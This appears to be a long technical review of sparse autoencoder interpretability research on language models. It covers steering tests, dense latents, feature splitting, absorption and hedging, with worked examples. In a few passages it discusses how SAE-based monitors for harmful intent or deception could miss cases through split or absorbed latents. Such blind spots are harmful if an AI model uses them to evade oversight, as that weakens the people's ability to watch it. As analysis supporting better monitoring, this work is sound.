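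To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B texts of at least 400 tokens. For each text, they collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had fired for at least five tokens in a row. The model continued the text once without intervention, once steered towards the first latent and once steered towards the second. To steer it, they removed the two latents' directions from the last token's activation vector and added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

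The steering score is the share of flips (cases where steering changed the judgement) that went in the intended direction. It would be about half if steering made the model switch topics at random. Several pairs exceeded 75%, and one in layer 13 reached 81.5%. The score does not measure how often steering works, because it excludes cases where the judgement stayed the same.

The researchers then repeated the judging with phrases on which the latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 pairs they list, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

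This is good evidence that the directions influence which topic the model writes about, and that the topic comes from the text at hand. But it is consistent with both a register and an abstract property. If the latent meant "main subject", steering towards it would produce more about the casino in one article and more about healthcare in the other. The judge would recognise each topic from phrases in the same article, but phrases about healthcare would not help it classify a continuation about a casino. Unclear judgements would therefore rise in the same way if the latent had a fixed abstract meaning.

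A noisy sum of many topic features could also produce this pattern. Only a few of those topics would be relevant to any one text, so the latent would look specific within a text but vague across texts. Steering would slightly strengthen all of the topics, and the preceding text would determine which ones appeared in the continuation.

Sun and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out an uninterpretable general property, although they think the specific ideas in the steered text favour binding. Running the same test on sparse latents with a known meaning would show how much of the rise in unclear judgements comes from the method itself. Another useful test would be to rewrite texts so that the main subject and the background swap places. If the latents followed these roles across many texts, "main subject" would be a good description of one of them. A register could also follow a consistent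 rule, such as always assigning the first topic to the same latent, but it would then have an abstract meaning, "the topic mentioned first". The two explanations differ only if no such rule holds across texts. In either case, "casino" would be the wrong label for latent 7541, even if it fitted the first article well.

### Signals for the model's output

A model's final matrix, the unembedding, converts the activation vector into a score for each possible next token. Some directions have almost no effect on any score. Sun and colleagues found the ten weakest using a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by the size of their effect. They then measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the subspace these ten span, which they call a quasi-nullspace.

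In layer 25, the last layer, 99.6% of latents had a share below 0.2. Three quarters of the rest were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a share of about 0.07, so 0.2 is well above chance. However, a latent with a share just above 0.2 can still point mostly outside the subspace.

These directions can affect how confident a prediction is. Before the unembedding, the model applies RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, a vector might have two entries, where the first sets the difference in score between two possible tokens and the second has no direct effect on either score. Normalising (2, 0) gives a first entry of 1.41, which gives the preferred token a probability of 80%. Normalising (2, 4) gives a first entry of 0.63, and the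 probability falls to 65%. The larger second entry lowers the probability only by increasing the divisor.

Sun and colleagues looked for this effect by holding the activation vector constant along a latent's decoder direction and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible tokens. They compared latents with a share above 0.3 with 50 random ones. Some of the high-share latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones did, especially latent 14325. Removing the information along its direction lowered the entropy.

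When they repeated this with the RMSNorm divisor frozen at its original value, entropy changed much less. In the example, changing (2, 4) to (2, 0) raises the probability from 65% to 80%, but with the divisor frozen it stays at 65%. Most of latent 14325's effect therefore seems to pass through the normalisation. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so knowing that a latent lies in this subspace is not enough to tell what it does.

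Each alphabet latent directly raises or lowers the scores of many tokens that share a first letter. One for R has a density of 0.16, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with that letter. In layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test. Only 21 of them were dense, but these made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Other alphabet latents are far more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", which has a density of 0.006. The test uses only the decoder weights, so it shows how an active latent affects the scores but not why it is active on a given token.

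### The direction of greatest variance

The latents that track the first principal component are generally not interpretable, and they pass the test only because of their direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) explains that this direction is so prominent because a few tokens in language models have extremely large values in a few dimensions. As a result, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B.

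Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model from different random starting points. Few latents were nearly parallel to the component, but those that were recurred in every run. Four models had one such latent and five had none. Gemma 2 2B had two, which fits the opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found in that model. Each model also had 38 to 106 latents that pointed only partly along the component, and almost none of these recurred. The component is therefore a stable property of the model, but most of the latents that help reconstruct it depend on the training run.

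Yet when Delisle and Tan set one of these unstable latents to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions often became much worse. In four models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the first principal component did 88% to 100% as much damage, on average, as removing the whole contribution. They attribute this to several latents adding up to the component while their other parts cancel out, so that removing one latent leaves the others' parts uncancelled. A latent can thus seem important to the model without representing anything on its own. The entropy test avoids this problem because it changes the model's own activation vector, not one latent in a reconstruction.

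### From early to late layers

Dense latents in the early layers mostly track position and word type. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and alphabet and nullspace latents become common in the last layers. The number of dense latents also jumps briefly in the first five layers, largely because of word-type latents. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps to variation in SAE training because they appear at density cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.1 but not at 0.2 or 0.3.

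The subspace that dense latents span changes similarly. To compare two layers, the researchers measured the principal angles between their subspaces, which are near 0° where the subspaces overlap and near 90° where they have little in common. Using latents with a density above 0.2, they found one shared subspace in layers 0 to 4 and another in layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differed clearly from both. Subspaces from randomly chosen non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular between every pair of layers.

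The overlap across the middle layers suggests that many of their dense latents capture the same continuing signals. The residual stream carries a signal forward until a later layer changes it, so the overlap is not independent confirmation from a dozen layers.

The six classes leave more than half of the dense latents unexplained. The classification relies on one model, with a single dictionary width and L0 at each layer. The 2026 studies on chemistry and massive activations extend parts of the classification to other models, but neither repeats the steering or entropy tests.

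### Density depends on the corpus

In a corpus of several languages, a latent's overall density is

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens in language k and $f_k$ is the latent's density in that language. Suppose a latent is active on 30% of Thai tokens and 0.1% of tokens in 14 other languages. In an equal mixture of all 15, its density is 2.1%. In a corpus that is 1% Thai, it is 0.4%. A researcher who measured density on either mixture would not call this latent dense, but it would be active on almost a third of the tokens in a Thai chat service.

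Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B. Their SAEs read the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream. They selected latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens in one of 15 languages and in at least 98% of that language's examples. Each latent also had to be less than half as dense in every other language. Of about two million latents, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's latents made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others, although English was an exception.

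The SAE's training data also seem to matter. In the sample used to train these SAEs, 74% of the documents were English and the rest were German, Spanish, French or Italian. These five languages all had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained mostly on English learns narrower English latents, which are not always dense. If so, a dense latent for Thai may partly reflect how little Thai was in the SAE's training data, as well as how the model represents the language.

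*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed to meet them as the data became less similar to the training data.

Most latents that are active in every sentence of a language are not specific to that language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found the latents in Llama 3.1 8B that were active somewhere in all 100 sentences they sampled from a language, then removed those that were also active in all 100 sequences of random tokens. This eliminated nearly all of them, typically leaving fewer than five per language. The removed latents seem to respond to things such as punctuation and whitespace, or to arbitrary symbols.

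This method measures activity per text instead of per token, which makes latents look denser. A latent that fired only on the marker at the start of every text would count as always active if the method includes that marker. Delisle and Tan found 62 latents of roughly this kind in an SAE for Llama 3.1. An always-active latent may therefore be dense, or it may respond only to a single token that every text contains.

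Even the label "language-specific" can be too broad. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used Andrylie and colleagues' method to compare Hindi in its usual script with the same sentences in Latin letters. The two versions shared almost no language-associated latents, and the latents for romanised Hindi did not match those for English either. Shuffling the words within sentences had a much smaller effect, especially in languages with a distinctive script. The results were similar in the larger models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even though these could translate romanised text reasonably well. A latent that is dense in Hindi news may therefore rarely activate in Hindi text messages written in Latin letters.

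## Feature splitting and what counts as one feature

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, for digits and for encoded ASCII text. A detector for Hindi likewise needs separate latents for text in Devanagari and text in Latin letters. A monitoring team that finds one such latent needs to know whether there are others, and whether the concept has natural parts at all.

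### Splitting, duplication and hierarchy

Duplicated latents have nearly the same direction and fire on the same inputs, whereas split latents cover different parts of a concept. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the image model CLIP with a method that optimises the latent activations separately for each input instead of computing them with an encoder. Five latents in one dictionary had a cosine above 0.7 with a single "beer bottle" latent in a ReLU SAE, but responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The cosine between any two of the five was about 0.5, which is roughly what one would expect if they shared only the beer-bottle direction (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Copies would have a cosine close to 1. Without a penalty on similar latents, the same method produced 5,564 copies in a dictionary of 12,288 latents.

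In a hierarchy, a general latent remains active alongside the specific ones, so a picture of a labrador activates both "dog" and "labrador". After a split, the general latent no longer exists. If it still exists but does not activate on labradors, this is called feature absorption.

A split does little harm when one can name the pieces. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. A person looking for punctuation can combine the three, although the model may use the general category, which no longer has its own latent. Other splits are arbitrary, as in the earlier example where ten latents each took a different tenth of a dense latent's tokens. One can still combine the known pieces but cannot predict from any description of them whether they cover a new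 text.

### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain the incentive to combine features using the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the combined latent reduces the L0 penalty from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), with equally good reconstruction. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model represents blue and square separately.

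Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty can also lead an SAE to split a hierarchy that the model represents. In an optimal dictionary under this penalty, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. This rules out a "Labrador" latent alongside a "dog" latent with a different direction. Replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed satisfies the condition, because the breeds exclude one another. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point, so splitting need not stop at any natural level. These results describe ideal solutions to the L1 objective and may not carry over to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

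A lower training loss is also weak evidence that the latents are better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a data distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Too weak a sparsity penalty can inflate the number of features an SAE finds. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tests on small networks with a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found levelled off with a moderate L1 penalty but kept rising with a very weak one, presumably because it did little to limit the use of unnecessary latents.

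### The first-letter task

Measuring splitting requires a concept with known boundaries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word, then ran the same vectors through Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

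They tested for splitting with k-sparse probes. For each letter, they trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that favours small weights, ranked the latents by the size of their weights, and fitted a new probe to the top k latents for each k from 1 to 15. If adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted a split.

In one SAE for layer 0, the score for "L" rose sharply when k went from 1 to 2. Latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". The score for "N" hardly changed as k increased, so a single latent did about as well as several. Whether the split in "L" is a nuisance depends on whether capitalization matters for the task.

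Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0, as one would expect if sparsity rewards narrow latents. Making an SAE wider can also split latents. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* reports that a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents had one for the word "talk", while an SAE with 49,152 had seven, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. But a wider dictionary does not always split a latent. When Choi and colleagues made dictionaries four times as wide, a "golden retriever" latent became six in their own kind of dictionary but stayed almost the same in ReLU and TopK SAEs.

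The F1 test is more sensitive to large pieces than to small ones. Suppose neither latent gives any false alarms, and the top latent covers everything except a share p of the letter's tokens. Adding a latent for the rest raises F1 by

$$1 - \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The jump is 0.33 for an even split, 0.053 if the second piece holds 10% of the tokens, and 0.026 if it holds 5%. The threshold of 0.03, which Chanin and colleagues chose after looking at examples, would therefore miss a piece with less than about 6% of the tokens. A jump can also occur without a split, because the probe may give the added latent a negative weight for firing on the first latent's false positives. The added latent is then not a piece of the concept.

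In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to the task with 36 SAEs for the same model. For each letter, they took the rarest latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. Most were too broad, and one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect "b" near the start. Zhang and colleagues then compared 58,104 pairs of nested prefixes, such as "s" and "st". The latents were nested in the same way in only 0.8% of pairs, and both prefixes had the same latent in 39%.

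The 70% rule favours broad latents, because it rules out both halves of an even split. The 5% figure therefore doesn't measure splitting alone. But it does suggest that the SAEs' categories often don't match letters of the alphabet, and some of the jumps in F1 may come from this mismatch.

### When the general latent comes back

A general latent that disappears at one width can return at a larger one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

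One example is a latent for the prefix "a". In the smallest SAE, a single latent detected 88% to 100% of the cases for each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still detected every "ah" but only 24% to 39% of the other three, which had their own latents. In the largest SAE, a general latent again detected at least 93% of each, and all four prefixes also had separate latents.

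Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent for all three, an SAE learns something close to "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so only one has to be active at a time and the general latent is lost. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat", but two latents must be active for a dog. The number of active latents, k, therefore matters as well as the width. The SAEs with up to 4,096 latents had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 for the smaller SAEs too, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared.

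This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result because the two objectives treat a second latent differently. An L1 penalty is higher for two active latents than for one combined latent. TopK adds no penalty for the second latent as long as the number of active latents stays within k. Consistent with this, Dorrell found no pairs that violated the optimality condition among 3,700 latents of an L1-trained SAE, while Peng and colleagues' largest SAE for one model had 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific latent, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns".

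Nobody knows how many features a language model has active at once, so it is hard to tell whether k is large enough. Peng and colleagues had also not yet tested their theory on the residual stream, which most SAE-based monitors would read.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness on SAEs for GPT-2 small by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of the added latents made reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, one of the larger SAEs had a latent for "make sure" with no close counterpart in the smaller one. Larger SAEs add new latents as well as splitting old ones.

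To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. For example, it expressed the direction of an "Einstein" latent as a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E".

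The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these decompositions leave out a lot. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the other four options were random latents, so knowing the rough topic would often have been enough.

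Bart and colleagues, who introduced the method, offer some causal evidence from an informal test. They found a combination of meta-latents that made GPT-2 small associate Tokyo with French and the euro while still placing it in Japan, so the meta-latents seem to affect the model separately here. The researchers do not claim that meta-latents are the true atoms, and there is little reason to expect them to be, since a meta-SAE has much the same training objective as the SAE it takes apart.

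### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn the same features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

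When SAEs were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear descriptions, so a single training run can miss interpretable latents. Agreement between seeds was lower for wider dictionaries and for larger k, the number of latents that can be active at once. The effect of k is some evidence against the idea that SAEs come closer to a fixed set of features when more latents can be active.

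Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the training method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. With Choi and colleagues' method, matched decoder directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six types of SAE. In their tests on artificial data with known features, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true directions (r = 0.90). Agreement cannot prove that a latent is correct, because two runs may share the same bias, such as a tendency to learn one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

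### Partial matches

A cutoff of 0.7 forces a yes-or-no answer even when two latents overlap only in part. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the overlap with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. The mass of a latent is its share of the SAE's total squared activation, with all decoder directions scaled to length 1. Moving mass from latent j in one SAE to latent k in another costs

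$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}\right)$$

where h is a latent's activation and E is the average over the text. The cost is 0 if the activations are proportional and 2 if the latents are never active together. All the mass has to move, and each latent in the second SAE has to receive exactly its own mass.

Suppose a latent splits into pieces that keep its decoder direction and divide its activations between them. If a piece receives a share s of the mass, the similarity between its activations and the original latent's, which is the fraction in the cost formula, equals √s. This similarity is 0.71 for each of two equal pieces and 0.58 for each of three. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore accept both halves of an equal two-way split but reject every piece of an equal three-way split. The cosine between decoder directions would be 1 in all cases, so whether two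 latents count as the same can depend on which similarity a researcher chooses.

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. On stories about families, latent 21 in one SAE sent 98.75% of its mass to latent 13 in another, and both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. Latent 13 is about 1.8 times as large, so this mass filled only 54.76% of it, and the rest came from other latents. Latent 21 therefore has an almost complete counterpart in latent 13 but accounts for only about half of it.

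A latent must send away 100% of its mass even when it has no good counterpart, so the transport cost matters as well as these percentages. The percentages also depend on the text, and a large percentage does not show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

### Are latents units of the model?

One argument holds that splitting shows latents are not units of the model. It has three premises:

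1. If latents were the model's own units, SAEs of any width and with any random seed would find the same ones.
2. In practice, changing the width splits latents, and changing the seed replaces many of them.
3. No width or seed has a better claim than the others to have found the right set.

The first premise is too strong. Even if the full list of units is fixed, a small dictionary does not have room for all of them, so it has to combine some and omit others. It is more reasonable to claim only that a dictionary's latents should stop changing once it is large enough and well trained.

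The second premise is true of many latents but not all. Most directions in Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs persisted, and even Paulo and Belrose found a sizeable group of shared latents.

The third premise is the hardest to settle. Peng and colleagues would favour a large dictionary with enough active latents, and Choi and colleagues' results give some reason to prefer dictionaries that agree across seeds. But neither approach has yet identified a stable, complete dictionary for a large language model. On the evidence so far, one cannot assume that a given latent is a unit of the model, though this does not show that the model has no units.

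Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Bart and colleagues compare levels of division to cells and organisms, both of which help us understand living things. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. On this view, there is no single right way to divide "L", since a spelling test can ignore capitals but an acronym detector probably should not.

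This reply works for a monitor as long as the chosen latents together cover the concept. Suppose harmful intent is split across 20 latents and the calibration texts activate only 18 of them. A monitor built from those 18 could score perfectly on the calibration set and still miss every text that activates only the other two. If each latent matches a kind of harm that people can name, someone might notice that one is missing and write examples of it, but an arbitrary split leaves no recognizable kind to look for.

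## Feature absorption and hedging

Feature absorption is harder for a monitoring team to notice than an arbitrary split that removes a general latent, because after such a split the team at least finds that no single latent covers the concept. With absorption, the general latent is still in the dictionary and fires on most of the texts it should, but not on those where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Feature hedging is a related failure in which the dictionary is too narrow to hold two correlated features separately, so a latent for one of them mixes in part of the other.

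### Why a sparse code silences the general latent

Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", is present on 30% of tokens, and a child feature, the word "short", is present on 10% and never occurs without its parent. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both have strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) on 20% of tokens, (1, 1) on 10% and (0, 0) on the remaining 70%.

A faithful SAE has one latent for each feature, with encoder and decoder directions that match the feature's own. Both latents fire on (1, 1), so the average number of active latents per token is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Another SAE rebuilds the same vectors with fewer:

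| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on (1, 0) | Activation on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Child | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The parent latent's encoder now has a negative weight on the child's direction, so its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. When both features are present, only the child latent fires, and its decoder supplies both directions. Reconstruction is still exact, but the average number of active latents falls to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so any sparsity penalty favours this SAE. The parent latent now fires in only two thirds of the cases where the parent feature is present. Its decoder direction is still correct, so inspecting that direction would not reveal the missed cases.

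Training can move from the first SAE to the second in small steps. Let the parent's encoder be (1, −δ) and the child's decoder be (δ, 1), with δ between 0 and 1. On (1, 1) the parent latent has activation 1 − δ and the child latent has activation 1, and the decoder still rebuilds the vector exactly. The average sum of activations, which an L1 penalty measures, is

$$0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot (2 - \delta) = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$$

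Chanin and colleagues prove that this sum falls as δ rises, provided the child sometimes occurs. Their proof assumes that the child's decoder direction can grow longer. If training fixes that direction's length at 1, the child latent must fire more strongly to compensate, but the sum still falls, from 0.4 to 0.34.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees a place among the k active latents. In one of Chanin and colleagues' tests, a parent feature was present on 40% of inputs and its child on 60% of those, while ten other features were each present on 15%. If each feature has its own latent that is active whenever the feature is present, an average of 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 latents are active. Absorption lowers the average to 1.9, because the parent's latent stays off when the child is present. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, slightly too few for the first code,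 and it learned the absorbed one. A similar shortage of active latents may explain why the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised k in their smaller dictionaries.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent activated at 1 for the parent alone but only 0.22 when the child was also present. With both present, the latent turned off when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The child latent contributes a fixed amount of the parent direction, and the parent latent adds only what is missing. Some absorption can occur even without a strict hierarchy. In a test where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation still fell to 0.67 on inputs with both.

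*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for a different trade-off, in which a dictionary keeps the shared parent direction and gives up the separate children. If k children are active and each has a distinct part of size α, leaving those parts out adds kα² to the reconstruction error and saves k − 1 active latents. The two codes cost the same when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and a larger sparsity weight favours the shared direction. Chanin and colleagues' kind of absorption has no such threshold, because it adds no error.

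### Detecting absorption in a language model

Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although a linear probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

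Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component by setting each latent to zero in turn and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from its decoder before setting the latent to zero, the effect nearly vanished. The model was therefore relying on the part of the "short" latent that carries the first letter.

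They turned this procedure into a metric for the first-letter task:

1. Train a probe for a letter, and use k-sparse probing to find the latent, or group of split latents, that represents it.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the others.
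4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

In the example with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect probe would give a rate of one third.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied a lot between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model, so it is not limited to the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. No SAE matched the probe's F1 score.

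These rates probably understate how often absorption occurs. The metric requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it ignores partial absorption. It also requires one dominant replacement, so it misses cases where several latents together replace the main ones. The metric doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, and removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

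Chanin and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the causal test. It measures what share of the probe direction in the activation vector comes from a candidate latent:

$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

Here z is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction, p the probe direction and x the activation vector. A latent counts as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold. The variant can add up the shares of several latents and allow the main latent to fire weakly. It works at any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the component.

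SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for SAEs, has made an absorption score a routine measurement. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) uses the score to check whether an SAE still works after pruning removes some of the model's weights. It computes the score at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, including layers the original causal test could not cover. Reconstruction scores average over all latents and tokens, so they can stay high while individual latents fail.

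The first-letter task remains a narrow basis for these scores. Every word has exactly one first letter, and the probe is a reliable standard for checking the latent. For a concept such as deception, people disagree about when a latent should fire, so it would be hard to tell whether it failed to fire because of absorption or because the case was borderline.

### Hedging

Now suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent. The activation vectors are the same as before, (1, 0) on 20% of tokens and (1, 1) on 10%. A latent along the parent direction rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly and misses the child's part of (1, 1), which gives an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent's direction turns by an angle θ towards the child, with the encoder and decoder kept the same, the error becomes

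$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is smallest, at 0.059, when θ = 22.5° and the latent points along (0.92, 0.38). This latent represents neither feature exactly, but its error is 41% lower than the correct parent latent's.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on pairs of features and found that the latent mixed the two. When one feature was the parent of the other, a stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent the mixing, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same tokens as the parent. When the features were only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty did prevent it, because a mixed latent would also fire on tokens with the second feature alone. When they were negatively correlated, the latent took on a negative part of the second feature, and the penalty did not help because a negative part never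 makes a latent fire more often.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added latents to a trained dictionary. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. A copy without the new latents received the same extra training. They then compared each old latent's decoder direction in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay in the subspace spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption would change the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

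This "hedging degree" was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. L0 mattered much less, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 hedged somewhat more. The measure probably includes some ordinary splitting, because when a new latent takes over part of an old one's range, the old latent's direction should also move away from the new one's.

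A smaller experiment added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The new latent fires on style sheets in web pages. Latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets, lost more in the new latent's direction than any other old latent. Since "rel" can also link other things, the two look like a parent and child. This is a single example, but nothing in the procedure required the SAE to produce a related pair.

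### Opposite effects of width

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso contrast the two failures:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Change to the general latent | Encoder gains a negative part of the child; decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both gain part of the other feature |
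| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Better |

As a detector, an absorbed latent misses particular cases, such as "short", but can be accurate on everything else, while a hedged latent is slightly wrong on many inputs. With the direction (0.92, 0.38), a correlated feature that appears alone would produce an activation of 0.38, which might or might not exceed the latent's threshold.

No dictionary width avoids both absorption and hedging. A wider dictionary reduces hedging by giving more features their own latents, but it also gives more child features a latent that can absorb the parent feature. Absorption need not keep increasing with width, however. Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary, which also had a larger k, recovered general latents that smaller ones had lost. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption rates mainly at two widths, 16,000 and 65,000.

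### When L0 is wrong

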